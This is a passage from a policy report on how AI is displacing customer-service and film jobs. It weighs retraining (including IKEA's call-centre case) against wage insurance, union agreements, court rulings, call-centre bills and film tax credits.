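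Only some training places go to people who have been laid off. Hyman and colleagues found that 57 per cent of trainees were in the adult programme, which gives priority to people on low incomes or public benefits. Another 35 per cent, about 49,000 a year, were in the programme for dislocated workers, and most of the rest were in more than one programme. Former customer service staff made up 4.2 per cent of the trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's records. At that share, former customer service staff would take about 5,800 places a year, or one for every 22 jobs the occupation lost.

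However, a net fall of 130,000 jobs doesn't mean that 130,000 people need training. So many people leave customer service each year that employers could cut that many jobs without dismissing anyone. Those who left might not want a course, and some of the people who would have replaced them would find work in a shop or a care home without training.

The number of people who need help can also be larger than the net fall in jobs. If call centres in Texas dismiss 50,000 agents while insurers in Ohio hire 20,000 beginners, the occupation shrinks by 30,000, but 50,000 people have lost their jobs. Not all of them would train. In the WIA trial, half of the people who could get a publicly funded course took some kind of training. If half of 130,000 people trained, they would need 65,000 places, nearly half of what WIOA funds in a typical year. This is a rough guide, because the people in the trial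 had already gone to a job centre for help.

### Who studios want to hire

In late June 2026 the Los Angeles Times collected the public job adverts of Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Nearly 30 of about 250 open posts were related to AI (Bahamonde, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza*, "AI bursts into Hollywood while the industry rejects it"). If posts stay open for two months on average, that means about 180 hires a year. Film and sound recording lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026 alone.

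The count leaves out the effects companies, which employ most effects artists, and any jobs the studios filled privately. It also includes jobs that have little to do with making films. Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony seemed to want AI staff for marketing, distribution and audience analysis, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*. Disney, Netflix and Amazon wanted people to build AI into effects, animation, sound and dubbing. Disney was looking for researchers with doctorates in computer graphics and AI. Its effects company, Industrial Light & Magic, wanted supervisors who could develop new ways of working, and its sound company, Skywalker Sound, wanted people to build models that separate and transfer voices. No studio advertised for anyone to make AI actors or scripts.

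These jobs can be very senior. Walt Disney Studios' *Production Innovation Technologist* (2026) describes a job paying between $158,800 and $205,400 a year for a specialist with deep expertise in 3D compositing who can solve the most complex problems with little supervision. An experienced compositor who has learned to use generative tools might get this job, but a junior roto artist would not. Netflix's new animation studio, INKubator, advertised jobs closer to ordinary film work in April, seeking compositors to work with experimental generative tools and a producer to manage budgets and small teams, according to ShowbizJobs (2026).

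Smaller employers also hire for AI film work, but mostly for single projects. Powershifter's *Nobody is hiring a prompter* analysed 531 adverts from 2024 to 2026 and found that 51 per cent were for contract, freelance or project work and 28 per cent for salaried jobs. Of the 434 employers, 382 had advertised only once. Most of the job titles put "AI" in front of an existing trade, such as animator or video editor, so many of these posts may have replaced older ones. Only one advert in five mentioned writing prompts.

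| Share of AI film adverts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use film terms such as framing, coverage or lens | 17% | 41% |
| Ask for consistent characters and images | 21% | 35% |
| Are for a film-maker or director | 8% | 16% |
| Mention leading or mentoring a team | 6% | 16% |
| Are for a general "AI artist" | 36% | 25% |

Powershifter is a studio that sells the kind of consistency it found employers asking for. It collected adverts from the public web, so it certainly missed some. But even if it found only one in ten, the total would be about 5,300 adverts over thirty months, while American film and sound recording have lost some 120,000 jobs since 2022.

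Pay is hard to judge because only 57 adverts gave it. The median was $120,000 for salaried jobs and $37.50 an hour for contract work. A freelancer working full time all year at that rate would earn $78,000, but few film freelancers work that much. Full-time work was far more common in engineering and machine learning, where 92 per cent of the adverts offered it.

Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026), which used American job adverts, offers some evidence that demand for creative staff has risen and that employers have become more explicit about AI skills. However, Adobe sells AI tools to these workers, and creative jobs include many outside film. An effects artist may well find more openings in advertising or design than in a studio, but would compete with people who already work there.

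### How many agents can move inside a company

Call-centre managers often say that they are moving agents rather than dismissing them. Gibson reports that in Gartner's 2026 survey, 71 per cent of customer service leaders were moving agents into different roles within customer service, 39 per cent were moving them to other parts of the business, and more than half had hired specialists to support AI. These are percentages of managers, so they do not show how many agents moved. A "different role" may also mean answering complaints instead of simple questions, with the same employer and perhaps the same pay.

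The size of the rest of the company limits how many agents can move to other jobs there. Suppose a bank cuts 100 of its 600 call-centre posts in a year, and 13 per cent of its 3,000 other staff leave, the average PwC found. That creates 390 vacancies, and the bank could place all 100 agents if about a quarter of the vacancies suited them. At the same rate, an outsourcing firm with 600 agents and 60 other staff would have only about eight vacancies. It could offer agents work for another client, but only while other clients needed more people.

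### What happened to IKEA's call-centre staff

Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA shops, is the best-known example of an employer that retrained its call-centre staff. When the pandemic closed shops and pushed customers online, its call centres received up to three times as many calls as usual. In 2021 it introduced a chatbot called Billie. By June 2023 it had retrained 8,500 call-centre workers, according to Ingka Group's *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* (2023).

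Cyprus Mail's *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023) described all 8,500 of IKEA's retrained call-centre workers as interior design advisers. Zillman (2026) visited the company's centre in Helsingborg, Sweden, for *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* and found two groups. One sells furniture and helps customers plan rooms, and the other handles the harder complaints and queries, so some of the 8,500 still work in customer service.

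The retraining took two years and was taught in person and online. Staff learned to use room-planning software and to ask customers what wasn't working in a room. Richard Richardson, of the Sheffield centre, attended a two-week "kitchen school" and visited a shop to examine worktops. New recruits now train for five or six weeks, much less time than most WIOA courses take. The agents already knew how to deal with customers, and many would have known the products and the delivery system.

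IKEA's chatbot, Billie, took over the work of far fewer than 8,500 people. Ingka says Billie resolved 3.2 million enquiries between 2021 and 2023, 47 per cent of those it received, and estimates that this saved nearly €13 million. If each enquiry would have taken an agent six minutes, that is 320,000 hours, or the work of about 100 full-time agents over two years. At 15 minutes each, it would be 250 agents. Most of the 8,500 therefore changed jobs because IKEA wanted to sell more by phone and video, and the fall in routine calls only made that easier.

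It is unclear how much the new sales work has grown. Ingka reported €1.3 billion of remote sales in the year to August 2022, or 3.3 per cent of its total, and aimed for 10 per cent. Zillman reports €1.08 billion and then €1.25 billion for the two most recent years, with yearly growth of 15 to 20 per cent. State of AI's *IKEA Really Did Retrain 8,500 Workers Instead of Firing Them* (2026) points out that sales growing at that rate could not have ended up below the 2022 figure, so the company has probably changed what it counts. The latest figure is still only about 3 per cent of revenue. Some of these customers would have bought the same kitchen in a shop or on the website anyway, so only part of the channel's sales is extra income that could pay for more advisers.

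New recruits in the sales job earn no more than ordinary agents. In July 2025 IKEA's *Remote sales advisor* (2025) offered £12.60 an hour at the Sheffield centre. A few months earlier IKEA's *Customer Service Advisor* (2025) had offered the same rate, or £25,552.80 a year, for an ordinary call-centre job in the city. The sales job required previous experience in sales or customer support, which the other advert only recommended. These are starting rates, and the retrained workers may have kept higher pay from their old jobs. But if the rates are typical, retraining protected people's jobs without raising their pay.

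In March 2026 Ingka announced 800 office job cuts, mainly in Sweden and the Netherlands, saying it wanted to simplify the organisation, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2026). Zillman reports that none of these cuts affected the sales centres and that the company attributed none of them to AI. Its chief digital officer, Parag Parekh, did not rule out future layoffs but expected the economy to be the more likely cause. Ingka's chatbot, Billie, now deals with 74 per cent of the customers who use it.

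The figure of 8,500 includes everyone who trained, whether or not they stayed. If 30 per cent of them left each year, the lower end of the usual range for call centres, about 2,900 would still work at IKEA three years after the training ended. IKEA's turnover may be much lower.

Other employers would find IKEA's approach hard to copy. State of AI argues that it worked because calls had surged and the company already had a sales business that needed staff. Zillman adds that private ownership lets the company try things that shareholders might resist. An agent who answers questions about phone bills for an outsourcing firm has no comparable product to sell, and the firm's client keeps any extra income from a sale.

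### Training for film and outsourcing staff

Film workers can learn to use AI tools through unions, industry bodies such as ScreenSkills and private courses. In its 2023 principles on AI, IATSE accepts the technology as a tool for members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it, according to Duke University. Courses in the tools fit that position, but they help only if employers then hire the people who took them.

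A course that teaches one generator will also go out of date quickly. In Powershifter's adverts, the video generator Kling rose from 13 to 30 per cent of tool mentions in a year, and Seedance rose from 2 to 19 per cent. Premiere, a decades-old editing program, also gained. An editor who already understands shots and pacing can learn a new generator as needed, but a newcomer who knows only one generator will have to start again when it is replaced.

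Placement rates, the share of trainees who find work afterwards, are a poor measure of film courses. If a provider counts one paid job as a success, two weeks on an advert counts the same as a year on a series. A more useful measure would compare trainees' paid days over the following two years with those of similar people who didn't take the course. Adobe surveyed 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training for creative work, but because they were still in training, the survey can't show how many will find it.

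In India, a roto artist's chance to learn compositing depends on the employer. A company that makes complete shots has compositing work to practise on and compositors who can teach it. A studio that sells only rotoscoping has neither, and falling orders leave it less money for a course.

The Philippine outsourcing industry offers few openings for people who retrain. Its industry association forecasts that it could add 180,000 jobs or lose 110,000 between the end of 2026 and 2028. Some call-centre agents could move into the industry's software or office services if it grows, but most people who retrain will have to look elsewhere if it shrinks.

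South Africa's industry is still growing. It created 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in 2025, its best year since 2018, according to industry body figures reported in *AI could reduce call centre job churn* (Von Maltitz, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of these jobs went to people under 35, and 71 per cent were in voice call centres. About three in ten of the people hired are the only wage earner in their household. Many of them first learn to do a formal job at the call centre. If voice bots took these jobs, a course would have to replace that experience as well as teach a new skill.

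Von Maltitz argues that AI could help by taking the most unpleasant calls, so that more agents stay long enough to become team leaders. His company, 1Stream, sells software for this. Better retention could help individual agents, but the number of team leaders depends on the number of agents. If there is one leader for every 15 agents, a centre that shrinks from 1,000 agents to 750 needs 50 leaders instead of 67.

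### The missing first job

People who retrain need a first job to practise in, and the tools are taking over many of the tasks that beginners used to do. Roto, prep and matchmove are entry-level jobs in visual effects. In animation, according to Cartoon Brew's *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI*, AI may automate colouring and in-betweening (drawing the frames between an animator's main poses). Beginners often learned by doing this work while someone more experienced corrected it.

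An effects company that cuts junior jobs could run short of experienced people, though not for several years. Suppose it has 20 compositors who each stay ten years, so it must replace two a year. It also has ten roto artists who each spend three years in the job, so about three a year are ready to move up. If a tool cuts roto hours by 60 per cent and the company keeps four roto artists, only one or two a year will be ready. The company could train more juniors than it needs, but freelancers can take their skills to a competitor, so each company has a reason to let others pay for the training. The shortage may appear only when the current compositors retire.

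When experienced people have lost their jobs, a newcomer with a certificate has to compete with them. A compositing graduate who applied in London in 2025 would have competed with artists who had film credits and had just left Technicolor's companies. Employers who can choose between them have little reason to hire the graduate.

Call centres have a similar problem. If half of the agents leave each year at a steady rate, a recruit stays for about 17 months on average. Six weeks of training takes up 8 per cent of that time. If AI takes the simple calls and a recruit needs six months of training to handle the rest, the share rises to about a third, and hiring someone experienced looks much cheaper. Agent-assist software counters this by helping beginners learn much faster. Even so, employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen behind so far.

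Finding someone willing to hire a beginner is less of a problem in occupations where supervised practice is part of the training. Student nurses work on hospital wards before they qualify, and apprentices have an employer from the first day. Former call-centre agents and displaced effects artists can both take these routes, but the effects artists would usually have to give up film.

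## Which losses does retraining leave, and what else could cover them?

An effects artist who retrains as a nurse gets steadier work, but a hospital won't pay her more for ten years of compositing experience. The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy group at the Brookings Institution, estimates that people displaced after many years in a job typically earn about $220,000 less by the time they retire. They lose less if they find similar work and much more if they have to change industry or occupation. Part of that difference probably comes from differences between the workers who are offered similar work and those who aren't, and the dollar figure is based on older data. Still, retraining prepares people for a different job, so even those who take a good course start with the larger loss.

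Trainees also give up wages while they study, and many start the new job for less than they used to earn. Older trainees may retire before a course pays off, as in the example of the three-year degree.

### Jobs taken from other applicants

A course can help one applicant at the expense of another. If 200 former call-centre agents apply for 50 IT support jobs, a certificate may determine who gets them without creating any more jobs. An ordinary randomised trial does not detect this, because the applicants who lose out may be in its control group.

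*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial designed to detect whether helping some jobseekers find work takes jobs from others. The researchers studied young, educated jobseekers in France. In each of 235 local labour markets, they first randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers who would get help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose the individuals. If jobseekers who got no help in the other markets do worse than those in markets where no one got help, the programme has taken jobs from them.

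Suppose that 20 per cent of jobseekers find a stable job in a town without the programme, and that in a second town, where half of jobseekers get help, 24 per cent of those helped find one but only 18 per cent of the others do. An ordinary trial in the second town would report a gain of six points. Compared with the first town, the people who got help gained four points, the others lost two, and the town as a whole gained one.

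After eight months, the French jobseekers who got help were more likely to have a stable job than those who did not get it. The gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce and where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated people. Crepon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

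Training may do better than help with a job search, which adds no skills. If a course qualifies someone for a nursing post that would otherwise stay empty, nobody else loses a job. The French result is more worrying for courses in office work, where there are usually plenty of applicants, and for courses in AI film tools when few studios are hiring.

### Wage insurance

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. It paid up to half the gap between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years, and they did not have to take a course. If a call-centre agent who had earned $34,400 a year took a job at $28,000, half the gap would be $3,200 a year, or $6,400 over two years.

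Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, measured the insurance's effect by comparing workers laid off shortly before and shortly after turning 50, among 76,500 workers from about 1,000 companies. The two groups are much alike, but only the older one could get the insurance straight away. Disability benefit rules also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed.

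Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. Over the four years they earned over $18,000 more, or 26 per cent, excluding the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner. Their new jobs were no worse than other people's, but the workers were no more likely to move to a different industry, which supporters of the idea had hoped they would do. The taxes on their extra earnings and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost.

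This is the strongest evidence for any alternative to retraining, but it has limits. Younger workers in the programme had to train to get extended benefits, so some were studying while the older ones were earning, and four years is too short for a long course to pay off. The researchers' simulations suggest that this does not explain the result. The workers were also older and had been in their jobs longer than most displaced Americans, so the insurance might do less for a 25-year-old agent. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) adds that employers might offer lower wages under a larger scheme, because they would know the government was topping them up.

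The effect of wage insurance also depends on its rules. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of the gap between workers' old and new pay, but only if they found full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. In the American programme, more than 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few took part.

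A trade programme is also a poor fit for AI, because an agent whose calls went to Manila might qualify while a colleague whose calls went to a voice bot would not. Insuring all displaced workers would avoid disputes about why each person lost their job. If 50,000 agents a year took the pay cut in the example, paying them would cost $320 million before any savings. A bill to reauthorise the trade programme has been with a House committee since March and has only Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026).

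### Support between jobs

Wage insurance requires an old wage and a date of dismissal, and many film workers have neither. Unemployment insurance has a similar gap. In the United States, claims generally depend on employer-reported wages, so an artist who invoices as an independent contractor usually cannot claim, though one on a studio's payroll may be able to claim between shows. The Hamilton Project's *Fundamental Restructuring of Unemployment Insurance* points out that unemployment insurance also does nothing for people who find a new job at lower pay. It proposes accounts that workers pay into, draw on when out of work and keep at retirement if unused. A freelancer could take such an account from job to job, but freelancers with little work could not put much in.

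Hollywood unions run health and pension plans that cover people across many employers, which suits project work. The plans run short of money when work declines, because employers contribute according to people's earnings or time worked. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) agreed to stricter rules in 2026 because work had declined and medical costs had risen. According to the WGA, a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year from July 2027 to qualify for health cover, compared with $46,759 in mid-2025. Writers can also save up credits to stay covered between jobs. They now earn the first credit each year by qualifying for cover, but from January 2027 they will need to earn $200,000 to get it.

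IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024) describes a new payment from streaming productions that funds the crew union's health plan regardless of how many hours crews work. The union also relaxed the pension rules for 2023, when the strikes stopped filming, so that 65 hours of work counted as a full year towards a pension.

Severance pay usually rises with length of service. IZA World of Labor notes that losses do too, so the rule is about right on average, but it gives some people too little and others too much. At one week's pay per year of service, an average American agent would get about $1,300 after two years in the job, while a young agent loses about $24,000 over five years on the earlier estimate. Severance gives nothing to a freelancer whose contract ends or to an applicant whom nobody hires.

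### What the unions have agreed about AI

Collective agreements can slow job losses. Writers, actors and directors in Hollywood all negotiated new four-year agreements with the studios in 2026. Of the writers who voted, 90 per cent approved theirs (WGA, 2026). Actors approved theirs with 91 per cent of the vote, although only 19 per cent voted (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The directors' board recommended their deal to members in June (DGA, 2026). The crews' agreement dates from 2024 and covers some 50,000 people (Los Angeles Times, *What's in the new IATSE deal?*, 2024).

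| Agreement | Main AI terms | Staffing and training |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2026–2030 | Studios must tell the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI | More series must employ two writers during production, besides the lead writer; $275,000 a year for training lead writers |
| Actors, 2026–2030 | Consent and pay for digital replicas; notice and bargaining before using invented AI performers | A principle that strongly favours human performers |
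| Directors, four years from 2026 | The director controls AI-generated footage | A skills programme that employers pay for |
| Crews, 2024–2027 | Nobody has to write prompts that displace a colleague; work with AI tools stays union work | A committee to develop AI training; notice before a studio subcontracts work |

The actors' terms are the most detailed. In 2023 their union, SAG-AFTRA, won informed consent and pay for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of real performers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the new terms require a producer who uses a performer's existing replica to pay at least the daily minimum rate. For films and series that start shooting from July 2027, studios will also need consent before they use a replica to dub an actor into another language. The consent rule protects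 the actor, but not the local voice performer who would have recorded the dub.

Producers said they do not intend to use an invented performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a replica of a real actor, but nobody has defined that phrase. If producers break the terms, the union can seek damages beyond what an actor would have earned. The rules apply only to characters that a human does not voice, and they hardly cover microdramas, the format in which AI displaced Chinese actors fastest. The union can ask for talks if the big studios start making microdramas on more than an experimental scale, but until then pay is negotiable.

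Actors' consent does little for crews, because when a replica saves a day of shooting, the actor is paid but the camera assistant loses a day's work. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, argues that the crew union should make AI as expensive as human work and demand minimum crew sizes when it negotiates again in 2027. Suppose an effects shot costs $2,500 by hand and $1,500 with a tool. A $1,000 charge would remove the studio's reason to cut staff. But if a company abroad can make the shot for $1,500 without the charge, the studio has a reason to send the work there, and Los Angeles has already lost a lot of work to cheaper places.

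Most effects artists have no such contract. In 2025 IATSE announced the first three contracts for effects workers, at Marvel, Walt Disney Pictures and the *Avatar* films. The Marvel group had 52 members when it voted to unionise (Morris, 2023, *The famously overworked visual effects workers*), and the *Avatar* group had just over 90. The agreements cover people who work for the production company, but not those at the effects companies, many of them abroad, that do most of the rotoscoping and compositing.

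No agreement requires studios to make more films, and it is too early to measure how the 2026 terms affect employment. Film jobs in Los Angeles kept falling under the crews' agreement, which has been in force longer, though they might have fallen faster without it.

### Court rulings on dismissal

Chinese courts have gone further than most in protecting employees. In the case of Zhou, the dismissed quality supervisor in Hangzhou, the judges held that adopting AI is a strategic choice, not the kind of major change that lets an employer end a contract, according to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them With AI* (2026). They suggested that employers retrain people or offer them a reasonable alternative.

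Jungco (2026) reports in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* that the company had to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000. That is a little over ten months of his old salary. A few published cases cannot show whether employers now dismiss fewer people. Higher dismissal costs could make companies more reluctant to hire permanent staff, and such costs don't affect a call centre that shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

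American employers can generally dismiss staff because a tool is cheaper. A lawsuit against Meta instead alleges that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. Such claims are also hard for workers to prove, according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit* (2026).

### Call-centre bills and rules

American proposals to protect call-centre jobs mostly target offshoring. *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), a summary from the Office of Senator Gallego, describes a bill that would require companies to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad. The department would publish the names of these companies, which would lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. Agents would also have to say where they are and whether the company is using AI, and transfer callers to the United States on request,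 according to Customer Experience Dive. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the bill went to a Senate committee in July 2025.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, proposed its own limits on foreign call centres in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026). It gave a cap of 30 per cent of customer service calls as an example and asked whether to phase it in, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026). Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers* reports that the communications workers' union complained that the plan did not address the main cause of job losses.

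A cap on offshore calls could even speed up automation. Suppose a company receives 1,000 calls and sends 600 of them to Manila. To meet a 30 per cent cap, it has to move 300 of those calls elsewhere. It could hire Americans to answer them or give them all to a voice bot. Either way, agents in the Philippines lose the work. The rule would protect American jobs only where a person is still cheaper or better than the software, and it might raise customers' bills.

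Other bills in Congress favour training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills in the year to March 2026 that dealt explicitly with AI and jobs, mainly aimed at better data and support for training. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced another, the US Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), which would set up a national board to support workers' training.

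### Film tax credits

Tax credits pay producers to film in a particular place, so they protect local crews from losing work to other places. In spring 2026 *Mayor Bass Announces New Pilot Program to Support Film Productions* (Los Angeles Mayor's Office, 2026) reported a 10.7 per cent rise in shoot days over the previous quarter and linked it to California's expanded credit. The credit cannot explain the whole rise, because shoot days rose by 496 and productions with the credit accounted for only about 360, nearly 7 per cent of the total. Filming fell again in the next two quarters. The credit may have done more for television drama, where it supported a third of shoot days.

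These counts do not show how many of the productions would have filmed in California anyway. If 60 out of 100 would have, the state pays for 100 productions to gain 40, and each extra one costs two and a half times the average credit. A credit on wages alone makes people cheaper compared with software, but a credit on all spending lowers the cost of both, so it does little to slow automation.

Much of the work a film tax credit attracts comes from somewhere else. In the directors' agreement, the studios' senior managers promised to lobby for a federal credit, which could bring films back from Canada or Britain. Crews there would lose the work, and effects companies in both countries would still have the same reasons to use AI.
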